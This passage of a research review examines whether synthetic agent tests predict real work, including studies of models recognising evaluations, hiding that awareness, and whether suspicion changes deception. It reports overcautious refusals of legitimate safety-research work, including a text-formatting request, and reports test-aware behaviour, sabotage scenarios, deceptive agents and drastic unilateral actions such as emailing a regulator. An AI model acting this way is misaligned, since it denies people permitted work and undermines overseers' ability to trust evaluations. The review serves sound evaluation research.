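On the ordinary tasks, the models did about as well as guessing. When shown a real and a simulated session side by side, most models picked out the simulated one less than half the time. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, did so 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, and the models' explanations often mentioned the high stakes.

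A weakness of the near-chance result is that all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions that it had produced itself. A session's style affects such judgements, so style may have hidden some of the clues in the environment.

The researchers also searched for unprompted mentions that the situation might be a test. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned this possibility in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. Mentioning the possibility doesn't necessarily mean that a model believed it, because models often raised it and then continued as if the situation were real.

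Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it will not be caught, so good behaviour in scenarios that models can recognise as artificial is limited evidence of how they would behave in real laboratories.

They argue that task-driven awareness distorts test results less when the tests use the same tasks as real work. If a model treats every request to weaken a safety monitor as a test, it will do so in a real laboratory too, so its behaviour in the test will still be representative. This argument fails if the test's tasks are more extreme than anything the model meets in use, which is likely when testers are looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

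Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research in the test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 also refused two genuine requests from the researchers, one of them to format text that described the scenarios. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the refusals did not depend on a simulated environment.

### More realistic simulations

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making Petri's tests harder to recognise. In the first, *critique refinement*, the simulating model drafts each message or tool reply, a copy of the tested model explains how to make it more realistic, and the simulating model revises it. Another copy of the tested model then chooses the more realistic version, all before the tested model sees the message or reply. In the main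 experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of refinement, and the four resulting versions were then compared in a knockout.

The second method, DISH, replaces the imitation harness with a real one, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. A program intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model, so the testers still control what the model sees.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the tested model two transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is how often the model chose the simulated one. If it couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

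| Tested model | All scenarios: ordinary Petri | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios: ordinary Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every rate rose, but the DISH experiment used few scenarios, and only its gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the methods worked best in the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%.

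Most of these scenarios have unusual tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers therefore also started simulations from the first user message of each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each simulation with the original session. Neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. In the Institute's similar comparison, the best model was right 62% of the time, a win rate of 38%. The newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, but the studies also used different prompts and transcripts. Either way, the Institute's near-chance result does not extend to the newer models.

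The score for concerning behaviour also changed in the refined tests, rising for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and falling for GPT-5.5. Lower awareness of being tested may explain some of the change, but the scores can't show how much, because the refined tests also made different requests, which were longer and less blunt. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary version but went along with some harm hidden in routine work in the refined one. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps in the ordinary version, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined version removed the situations that prompted them.

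### What agents notice in a simulated office

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) recorded what agents noticed about synthetic tools. Five agents represent the employees of an invented company and use a simulated message service, calendars, a task board and a clock. Two employees, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them must. When colleagues ask why they refuse, Alice's and Carol's agents can't be honest, keep the reason secret and get what their employee wants all at once.

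Language models searched the agents' reasoning for remarks that treated the world as artificial and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What the remark concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The situation as a whole | This is a constructed simulation |
| Mechanics | How the environment runs | The clock moves on a little with each tool call |
| Objective | What the scenario is meant to test | The test wants the agent to keep the secret |
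| Fictionality | Whether the people and data are real | The colleagues are probably simulated |

The first search found 3,768 sentences, but a second check kept only 1,417. Most of the rejected sentences correctly described the agents' world, in which every employee has an AI assistant that wakes when a message arrives. A search without the second check could greatly overstate the agents' awareness that their setting is artificial.

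In 70 runs with seven open-weight models, 90 of 350 agents (26%) treated the situation, people or data as constructed. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90. Another 38 agents (11%) noticed only that the environment was simulated, and about 85% of their remarks concerned the clock. One agent worked out that each check for new messages took about five seconds of simulated time, so a four-minute wait would take about 48 checks. Noticing the simulation can affect an ability score, because counting calls to manage time may not work in a real office.

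Suspicion had no clear link to deception. Among the agents for Alice and Carol, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test made false or misleading claims, compared with 66 of the 89 that voiced no awareness. The odds ratio is:

(34 / 7) / (66 / 23) ≈ 1.7

A ratio of 1 would mean no link. Much of the difference is because 31 of the 41 suspicious agents ran on DeepSeek models, which deceived at similar rates whether or not they suspected a test.

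Taraz and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a large effect. However, if the agents were independent, a rough 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.7 to 4.3. Suspicion therefore probably didn't make agents much more honest, but it could have made them considerably more deceptive. The comparison also counts only suspicion that agents stated.

### Which features of synthetic tools give a test away

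An invented database may have too few records, prices that are too neat, or tools that reply instantly. It is plausible that agents notice such things, but none of these studies changed them one at a time. The evidence concerns other features:

| Feature | Evidence that it gives a test away |
|---|---|
| High-stakes tasks | Models cited them when they classified the Institute's scenarios |
| An imitation harness | Replacing it with a real one raised the realism win rate, significantly for two models |
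| An odd clock | It was the main clue for agents that noticed only the simulation |
| Odd timestamps or message authors | Some agents in *Trilemma* blamed them on the scenario's author |
| Thin records, neat values, instant replies | Conjecture |
| Overly polite simulated customers | Conjecture |

Of these cues, the simulated clock is the most similar to instant replies, but agents noticed how simulated time passed, not how quickly a tool answered. To test the conjectures, a benchmark builder could run the same WorkBench tasks with 500 emails and with 50,000, or with and without delays in the tools' replies, and then ask the agent whether it had been in a test.

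Agents can also miss serious oddities. In eight *Trilemma* runs, a faulty calendar tool showed that Bob had nothing planned all day, and his agent accepted the result.

Quiz questions may be easier to recognise as tests than tool tasks. Donnelly and colleagues searched the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, for remarks about being given a test question. They found them in 34.5% of cases on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 2.0% on AgentHarm, a set of tool tasks. The rate was 7.5% in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The low rate on AgentHarm doesn't mean that its tasks seem real, since the model may have recognised the test without any remark in its reasoning.

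### Awareness that a model doesn't voice

The fall in unprompted mentions from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is one reason to distrust models' statements as a measure of whether they recognise an artificial setting, and the realism study gives another. In an 11-round version of critique refinement, Opus 4.7's score for voiced suspicion fell from 19% to under 1%, which alone would have suggested that the problem was almost solved. But when asked to compare transcripts, the model still judged the real one more realistic 89% of the time.

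The best available way to estimate how often a model suspects a test is to use two measures together. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat how often a model voices awareness of a test as a lower bound, and its ability to recognise a test when asked as probably close to an upper bound. The second figure may be too high because the question itself suggests a test, and the model may not have thought about one while working. It may be too low if the model answers dishonestly. For Opus 4.7, the gap between the two measures is too wide to give much indication of how often it suspected a test.

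Researchers would like to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is aware of being tested, but to check whether a method works, they need cases where they already know the answer. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such cases by training a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, but none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

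The symbol is a doubtful sign of awareness in agents, so the experiment is better evidence about quiz questions than about tool tasks. On MMLU, the trained model used the symbol in 99.7% of answers when the prompt identified it as a model that follows this rule. On AgentHarm, the model used the symbol in only 6.3% of cases, even when the prompt added that it was in an evaluation.

A tester who cares about conduct can partly avoid the problem by keeping the task and requests fixed while varying how artificial the tools look. If the agent behaves the same in both versions, the tools' appearance probably doesn't affect its choices. The test still wouldn't show what the agent would do if it were convinced that the setting was real.

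## Whether synthetic scores predict results on real work

Even an agent that never treats a task as a possible test may do much worse at real work than on the benchmark. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to predict. A shop owner deciding how many staff to keep needs to predict a *level*, such as the share of refunds an agent will get right. An owner choosing between two agents needs only their *ranking*. A developer considering adding a calculator needs to predict its *effect* on the agent's results.

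### Levels, rankings and effects

Suppose three agents handle refunds in an invented shop and then in a real one.

| | Synthetic tasks | Real tasks | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 40% | 50 |
| Agent B | 80% | 35% | 45 |
| Agent C | 70% | 20% | 50 |

The synthetic scores are poor predictions of agents' scores on real work, because they are 48.3 points too high on average. They rank the three agents correctly, but this is weak evidence that they can predict rankings. Three agents can finish in six orders, so a test unrelated to refunds would produce the right order by chance one time in six. With five agents, that chance would be one in 120.

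If the gap is steady, the owner can correct for it. The best-fitting straight line through these three points is the synthetic score minus 48.3, which is within 3.3 points of each agent's real result. For a fourth agent that scores 85% on the synthetic tasks, the line predicts about 37% in the real shop. This only works if the owner already has real results for several agents and the new agent resembles them. An agent trained on tasks like the benchmark's might score 95% without being any better at real refunds.

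An effect can be stated as a proportion or in percentage points, and it may stay the same by one measure but not the other. Suppose an instruction to reread the fee rule halves agent B's failures in both shops. Failures fall from 20% to 10% in the invented shop, a drop of 10 points, and from 65% to 32.5% in the real shop, a drop of 32.5 points. Researchers testing whether an effect carries over therefore have to say beforehand which measure they expect to stay the same.

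### Comparing synthetic data with the data they imitate

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues), released in May 2026, is a framework for measuring how well synthetic test data stand in for real data. Companies often can't test agents on records of actual use, because the records contain private information or there are too few of them, so they may have a language model write similar records instead. A record typically contains the user's instructions, the agent's replies, the tool calls and a final answer. SynAE compares the synthetic records with the real ones.

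The framework looks at three properties. *Validity* is the share of synthetic records whose tool calls or answers do what the user asked. By default, a language model judges this, and its agreement with human labels on 100 records was moderately good (κ = 0.61). *Fidelity* is how closely the synthetic records resemble the real ones, for instance in how often each tool appears. *Diversity* is how much the synthetic records differ from one another. One measure of diversity, the Vendi score, starts from a table of similarities between all m records, divides it by m and takes its eigenvalues λ:

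Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the records are identical and m if they have nothing in common, so it is roughly a count of the different records in the set.

Two of the fidelity measures deal directly with prediction. Let s_j be agent j's success rate on the synthetic tasks, r_j its success rate on the real ones, and h the number of agents. The *task difficulty difference* is the average gap:

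TDD = (1/h) Σ |s_j − r_j|

To compare rankings, Wang and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. If d_j is the difference between agent j's positions in the two rankings and there are no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_j² / (h(h² − 1))

They call this measure "ranking divergence", although a higher value means the rankings agree more. For the three agents in the invented example, the difficulty difference is 0.483 and the rank correlation is 1.

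The experiments also used three agents, all based on small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With three agents and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and two unrelated rankings would give 0.5 or more half the time.

For real data, the researchers used three benchmarks: T1, which has 225 conversations about tourist attractions; 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL); and 260 yes-or-no questions from ACPBench, which tests planning. They then made synthetic versions in several ways. They blanked out words and had a model fill them in, repeated one record many times, had a model write new records from a few examples, and used a commercial data generator from NVIDIA. Some of the results show how easily level and ranking come apart:

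| Benchmark | Synthetic version | Difficulty difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench | One question repeated 260 times | 45.5 points | 1.0 |
| T1 | New conversations written without examples | 3.3 points | 0.5 |
| T1 | NVIDIA generator, temperature 0.1 | 12.9 points | 1.0 |
| T1 | NVIDIA generator, temperature 0.5 | 32.3 points | 0.5 |

A benchmark that asks the same question 260 times ranked the three agents correctly. Nobody would choose an agent this way, so the result is a good reason to distrust perfect rank correlations based on three agents. The conversations written without examples were close to the real ones in difficulty, but only about 4% of their final answers closely resembled the real answers, and the agents' ranking changed.

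The runs with the NVIDIA generator show that synthetic data can change how agents rank. On the original T1 data, the three agents scored 100%, 63.6% and 96.0%. They scored 100%, 56.4% and 64.4% on data generated at temperature 0.1, and 100%, 32.0% and 29.7% on data generated at temperature 0.5. The third agent led the second by 32 points on the original data and by 8 at temperature 0.1, but trailed it by 2 at temperature 0.5. The generator's temperature was the only setting that changed between the two synthetic sets. The first agent scored 100% on all three sets, so its scores give no information about their difficulty.

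The difficulty measure also seems to have errors. The BFCL results include a version with no words blanked out, which matches the original perfectly on every other fidelity measure. Yet its difficulty differs from the original's by 14.6 points, a larger difference than for any version padded with repeated records. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote the reference tool calls and answers for many of the synthetic versions and was one of the three agents tested, so it may have had an advantage on those tasks.

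The main limit on these results is that the "real" data are themselves benchmarks, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. BFCL's services are simulated, and ACPBench's questions are about puzzles such as moving cars by ferry. The experiments therefore test whether synthetic data resemble a benchmark, not whether they resemble actual use. A company could run the same comparison with its own records, which would be much better evidence about its customers. But the test would still miss how customers react to what the agent does, because the user's messages are fixed in advance.

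### Training in one synthetic world and testing in another

Training can also provide evidence. If an agent trains only on invented tools and then does better with different ones, it has learned something more general than how to use the tools it trained on.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind, run at Apple. In the researchers' pipeline, SynthAPI, a language model wrote the code for 64 invented apps with a total of 10,472 functions, then wrote 458,752 tasks that use them. A strong model attempted the tasks, and smaller models learned to imitate its successful attempts. The researchers then tested the smaller models on new SynthAPI apps and on three existing benchmarks. Two of the researchers had helped build one of those benchmarks, ASTRA-Bench. The table shows the smaller models'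 success rates before training and after training on the full set of tasks.

| Test | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 14.7% → 66.4% | 26.4% → 77.0% | 61.5% → 81.5% |
| BFCL, several turns | 27.3% → 51.1% | 39.3% → 53.6% | 54.4% → 65.0% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4% → 74.2% | 71.8% → 76.8% | 80.2% → 82.3% |
| New SynthAPI apps | 0.3% → 53.0% | 1.5% → 64.0% | 20.0% → 69.8% |

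Every score rose, even though the first three benchmarks have different apps and tools from those used in training. This is good evidence that the skills carry over to similar tasks in other synthetic environments, which Kane calls generalisation. It doesn't show that they carry over to real services, which would be extrapolation in Kane's terms, because all four tests are simulated, as Szot and colleagues state.

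The gains were also uneven. The 9-billion-parameter model gained 62.5 points on new apps from the pipeline used to train it, but only 5 points on ASTRA-Bench. After training, it beat the untrained 27-billion-parameter model by 44 points on the SynthAPI apps but did slightly worse on ASTRA-Bench, so ranking the two by SynthAPI score would have put them in the wrong order for ASTRA-Bench. This is the coaching problem that Cronbach and Meehl described, and it means that a correction based on untrained agents may fail for trained ones.

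The researchers also compared two training recipes with 32,768 tasks each. One used 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each. The other used 64 apps with 128 instructions each, but gave every instruction four different starting databases and added more irrelevant records. The more varied recipe did better in all 12 combinations of test and model size, by between 0.3 and 7.0 points, so the effect carried over in direction but not in size. Its advantage was between 1.2 and 3.9 points on BFCL and ASTRA-Bench, which are fairer checks because the researchers had developed the recipe using AppWorld and their own apps.

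Whether training improved a model's score could depend on the test. With 32,768 tasks, both recipes raised the largest model's scores on AppWorld, BFCL and the new SynthAPI apps but slightly lowered its score on ASTRA-Bench.

Szot and colleagues also predicted levels, with some success. They first put the scores on a common scale, where 0 is a model's result before training and 1 is the best result that any model in the study achieved. They then fitted this formula separately for each model size:

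P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

A is the number of apps, T the number of instructions per app, S the number of databases per instruction, and D the amount of data in each database. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The researchers fitted the formula to all runs except the top quarter by computing power, then used it to predict the results of that quarter. The average error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks.

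The researchers accurately predicted the level of the scores for runs much larger than any they had used to fit the formula. But that level is an average over AppWorld and SynthAPI's own apps, so the formula predicts synthetic results from features of synthetic training data. A similar formula for real work would need to be fitted to real results.

#### Mock tools and mock users

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, had a language model simulate the tools as well as the user. They generated 15,096 tasks and then removed details from the instructions. In one task, the user reports that a checkout service is failing but doesn't mention that a new version has just gone live, so the agent has to ask. During training, another model awarded points for reaching subgoals and asking the necessary questions, but gave none if the agent did something forbidden.

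The researchers call their main tests, BFCL and TAU-2 (a newer version of τ-bench), "real-world agentic benchmarks". The customers and bookings in TAU-2's airline and shop tasks are invented, though, and a language model played the customer. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model scored after different kinds of training.

| Training | TAU-2 airline | TAU-2 telecom | TAU-2 retail | BFCL |
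|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.5% | 28.1% |
| Maths and search problems only | 22.0% | 26.1% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| Synthetic tool tasks with full instructions | 22.0% | 28.9% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| Synthetic tool tasks with hidden details | 34.5% | 38.2% | 57.2% | 42.6% |

Training on tool tasks with full instructions added almost nothing to the gains from maths and search problems. Hiding details from the instructions added between 9 and 22 points on TAU-2 but only 3.5 on BFCL, probably because the agent learned to question a simulated user, and TAU-2 tests that skill with another simulated user. The experiments with human customers showed that people reveal information differently, so the gain could be larger or smaller with real customers.

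On other tests that used a real tool, Google's search service, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.2 to 12 points higher than a model of the same size trained on 30,000 maths and search problems. The first model's training had also included about 4,000 maths and search problems from the same collection. Because the two models' training differed in several ways, we can't tell how much of the lead came from practising with mock tools.

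### Tests based on professional work

Builders can also start from real documents. In *WorkGenesis*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the web for public files suited to 65 occupations, then had a language model invent a work request and any missing files to go with them. An agent attempted each task. If it lost points because the request, files or scoring criteria contradicted each other, the system repaired the task and tried again. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of these tasks.

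They tested it on three benchmarks of professional work. On APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from bankers, consultants and lawyers, the share of tasks it passed rose from 13.4% to 25.2%. On the main part of JobBench, its score rose from 15.0 to 25.2. On GDPval, its Elo rating, which reflects how often a model's work wins against that of others, rose from 1053 to 1352. These tasks are closer to paid work than booking simulated flights, but language models graded the output and no employer used it.

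The published scores cover 13 models, enough to compare GDPval and APEX-Agents using the two measures from *SynAE*. Scores range from 70% to 92% on GDPval and from 12% to 39% on APEX-Agents. The average gap is 62 points, but the rank correlation is 0.84, which is very unlikely to arise by chance with 13 models. GDPval's score here gives credit for each criterion that the work meets, while APEX-Agents requires the work to meet all of them, so the gap doesn't mean that one benchmark is more realistic.

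Much of the agreement in ranking comes from the difference between large and small models. Among the seven models with at most 35 billion parameters, the correlation is only 0.57, and unrelated rankings would correlate at least that strongly about one time in ten. Most buyers compare agents of similar strength and price, so a correlation across all sizes probably overstates how useful a benchmark is to them.

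Whether a synthetic test predicts real work depends on what counts as good work, and changing how the work is graded can reverse a result on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than the newly trained model on GDPval's criteria, 87.2% to 86.7%, but had a lower Elo rating, at 1304. Training on the first 5,000 tasks raised the new model's Elo rating but slightly lowered its score on the criteria, a drop the researchers attribute to tasks it couldn't finish within its turn limit.

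### One effect in puzzles, code and websites

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, looked for the same effect in invented puzzles and in tasks from well-known benchmarks. They studied how well language models keep track of an exact state over many steps, and how much a tool helps. In the main puzzle, the model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping adjacent items. It either has to reason in words or can call a program that solves the puzzle exactly.

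The researchers assume that the chance of an error rises with each step. At step d, it is:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

The chance of getting through d steps without an error is then at most about:

exp(−ε₀d − γd² / (2L))

For GPT-4o, they use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150, and the limit falls to 50% at about 22 steps, a number they call the *deterministic horizon*. They chose the values to fit GPT-4o's results, so the curve describes those results rather than independently predicting them.

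GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 steps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. This drop is one reason why an agent's score on synthetic tasks is such a poor predictor of its success rate on real work. An agent could score 78% on a benchmark of 10-step tasks and fail most of the time in a job that requires 30 steps, even if both demand the same ability. Benchmark builders can help readers predict results in longer jobs by reporting accuracy for each number of steps as well as the average.

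To see whether the pattern appears elsewhere, Guo and colleagues selected 500 tasks from each of three existing collections: SWE-bench (bugs from real code repositories), WebArena (imitation websites), and Spider (database questions). They picked tasks that require exact tracking, such as bugs that involve several files. The table shows success rates with and without the exact solver.

| Tasks | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with solver | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | Claude Opus 4.5 with solver |
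|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of more than 20 steps | 28.3% | 89.7% | 34.8% | 93.6% |
| SWE-bench subset | 24.1% | 86.4% | 29.6% | 91.2% |
| WebArena subset | 21.3% | 84.2% | 26.8% | 89.7% |
| Database questions | 31.4% | 88.9% | 36.2% | 93.1% |

The solver added 57 to 63 points in every row. GPT-4o's 50% point was also similar, at 22 steps on the puzzles and 19 to 21 on the other tasks. On this evidence, the puzzles predicted the solver's effect on the other tasks well, and the two models' scores and ranking were similar across tasks.

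This result has several limitations. Guo and colleagues selected the benchmark tasks for the same feature that makes the puzzles hard, so the tasks can't show how common that feature is in ordinary programming or web browsing. The close match in size also depends on which puzzles they counted. On ten-step puzzles, GPT-4o already solves 78% without help, so a solver could add at most 22 percentage points. They describe their gains as an upper limit because real tools are rarely as good as an exact solver. They also did not check whether the models had seen the benchmark tasks during training.

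The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that an effect found in a synthetic puzzle can appear in other tasks that require the same ability. SWE-bench and WebArena are also benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect appears when agents are in actual use.

### Accepted patches, a real shop and paid projects

None of these five studies compares agents' scores on a synthetic tool benchmark with the same agents' results in deployment. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with any more realistic setting.

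Comparing synthetic scores directly with real work requires a real outcome, such as whether a software project accepts a code change, how much profit a shop makes, or whether a paying client approves a project. Each of these outcomes differs from a synthetic test in more than realism, and the other differences can easily explain a drop in score.

A code change, or patch, passes a benchmark if the changed program then behaves correctly in a set of tests. The maintainers of a project also consider whether the code is readable and whether they want the change at all. Suppose maintainers would accept 50% of an agent's passing patches. If the same maintainers, without knowing who wrote what, would accept only 80% of the human-written patches that the project had previously merged, then part of the agent's rejection rate comes from strict or inconsistent reviewing. The agent's acceptance rate is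 about 63% of the human rate (50/80). Human contributors can also respond to a reviewer's comments, while an agent in a benchmark often can't.

The main difference between a simulated shop and a real one is that a tester can run the simulation a hundred times from the same starting point, while a month in a real shop gives only one result. If an agent makes a profit in 70% of simulated runs and then loses money in the real shop, that is weak evidence against the simulation, because the agent would lose money 30% of the time even if the simulation were perfect. Real staff may also correct the agent's mistakes, and customers who know that an AI runs the shop may try to trick it. The record of the agent's actions in the real shop can still show which mistakes also happen outside the simulation.

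Paid projects usually differ from synthetic benchmarks in their tasks as well as in having real clients. A client may want a video or an architectural drawing, which no refund benchmark tests. If an agent handles 75% of synthetic refunds correctly but completes only 5% of paid projects, most of the difference may come from the kind of work. To find out whether the benchmark predicts results on real work, researchers would have to compare its scores with results on paid jobs that require the same abilities, such as updating records or answering customers.

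The most informative design changes one thing at a time, as the τ-bench experiments with human customers did. A shop could do something similar by having the agent propose refunds for real orders in its usual harness, while staff decide what to pay. Nobody would lose money through the agent's mistakes, and the shop could judge each proposal by both the benchmark's rule and the staff's decision.

The amount of data needed depends on what the synthetic score is supposed to predict. If it is an agent's success rate on real orders, a sample of 200 would give a margin of error of about 7 points for a rate near 50%. If it is the ranking of agents, the number of agents matters as well as the number of orders, and three agents are too few. If it is the effect of a change, such as a new instruction, the shop could randomly assign orders to an agent with or without the change. With success around 50%,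 it would need about 390 orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.
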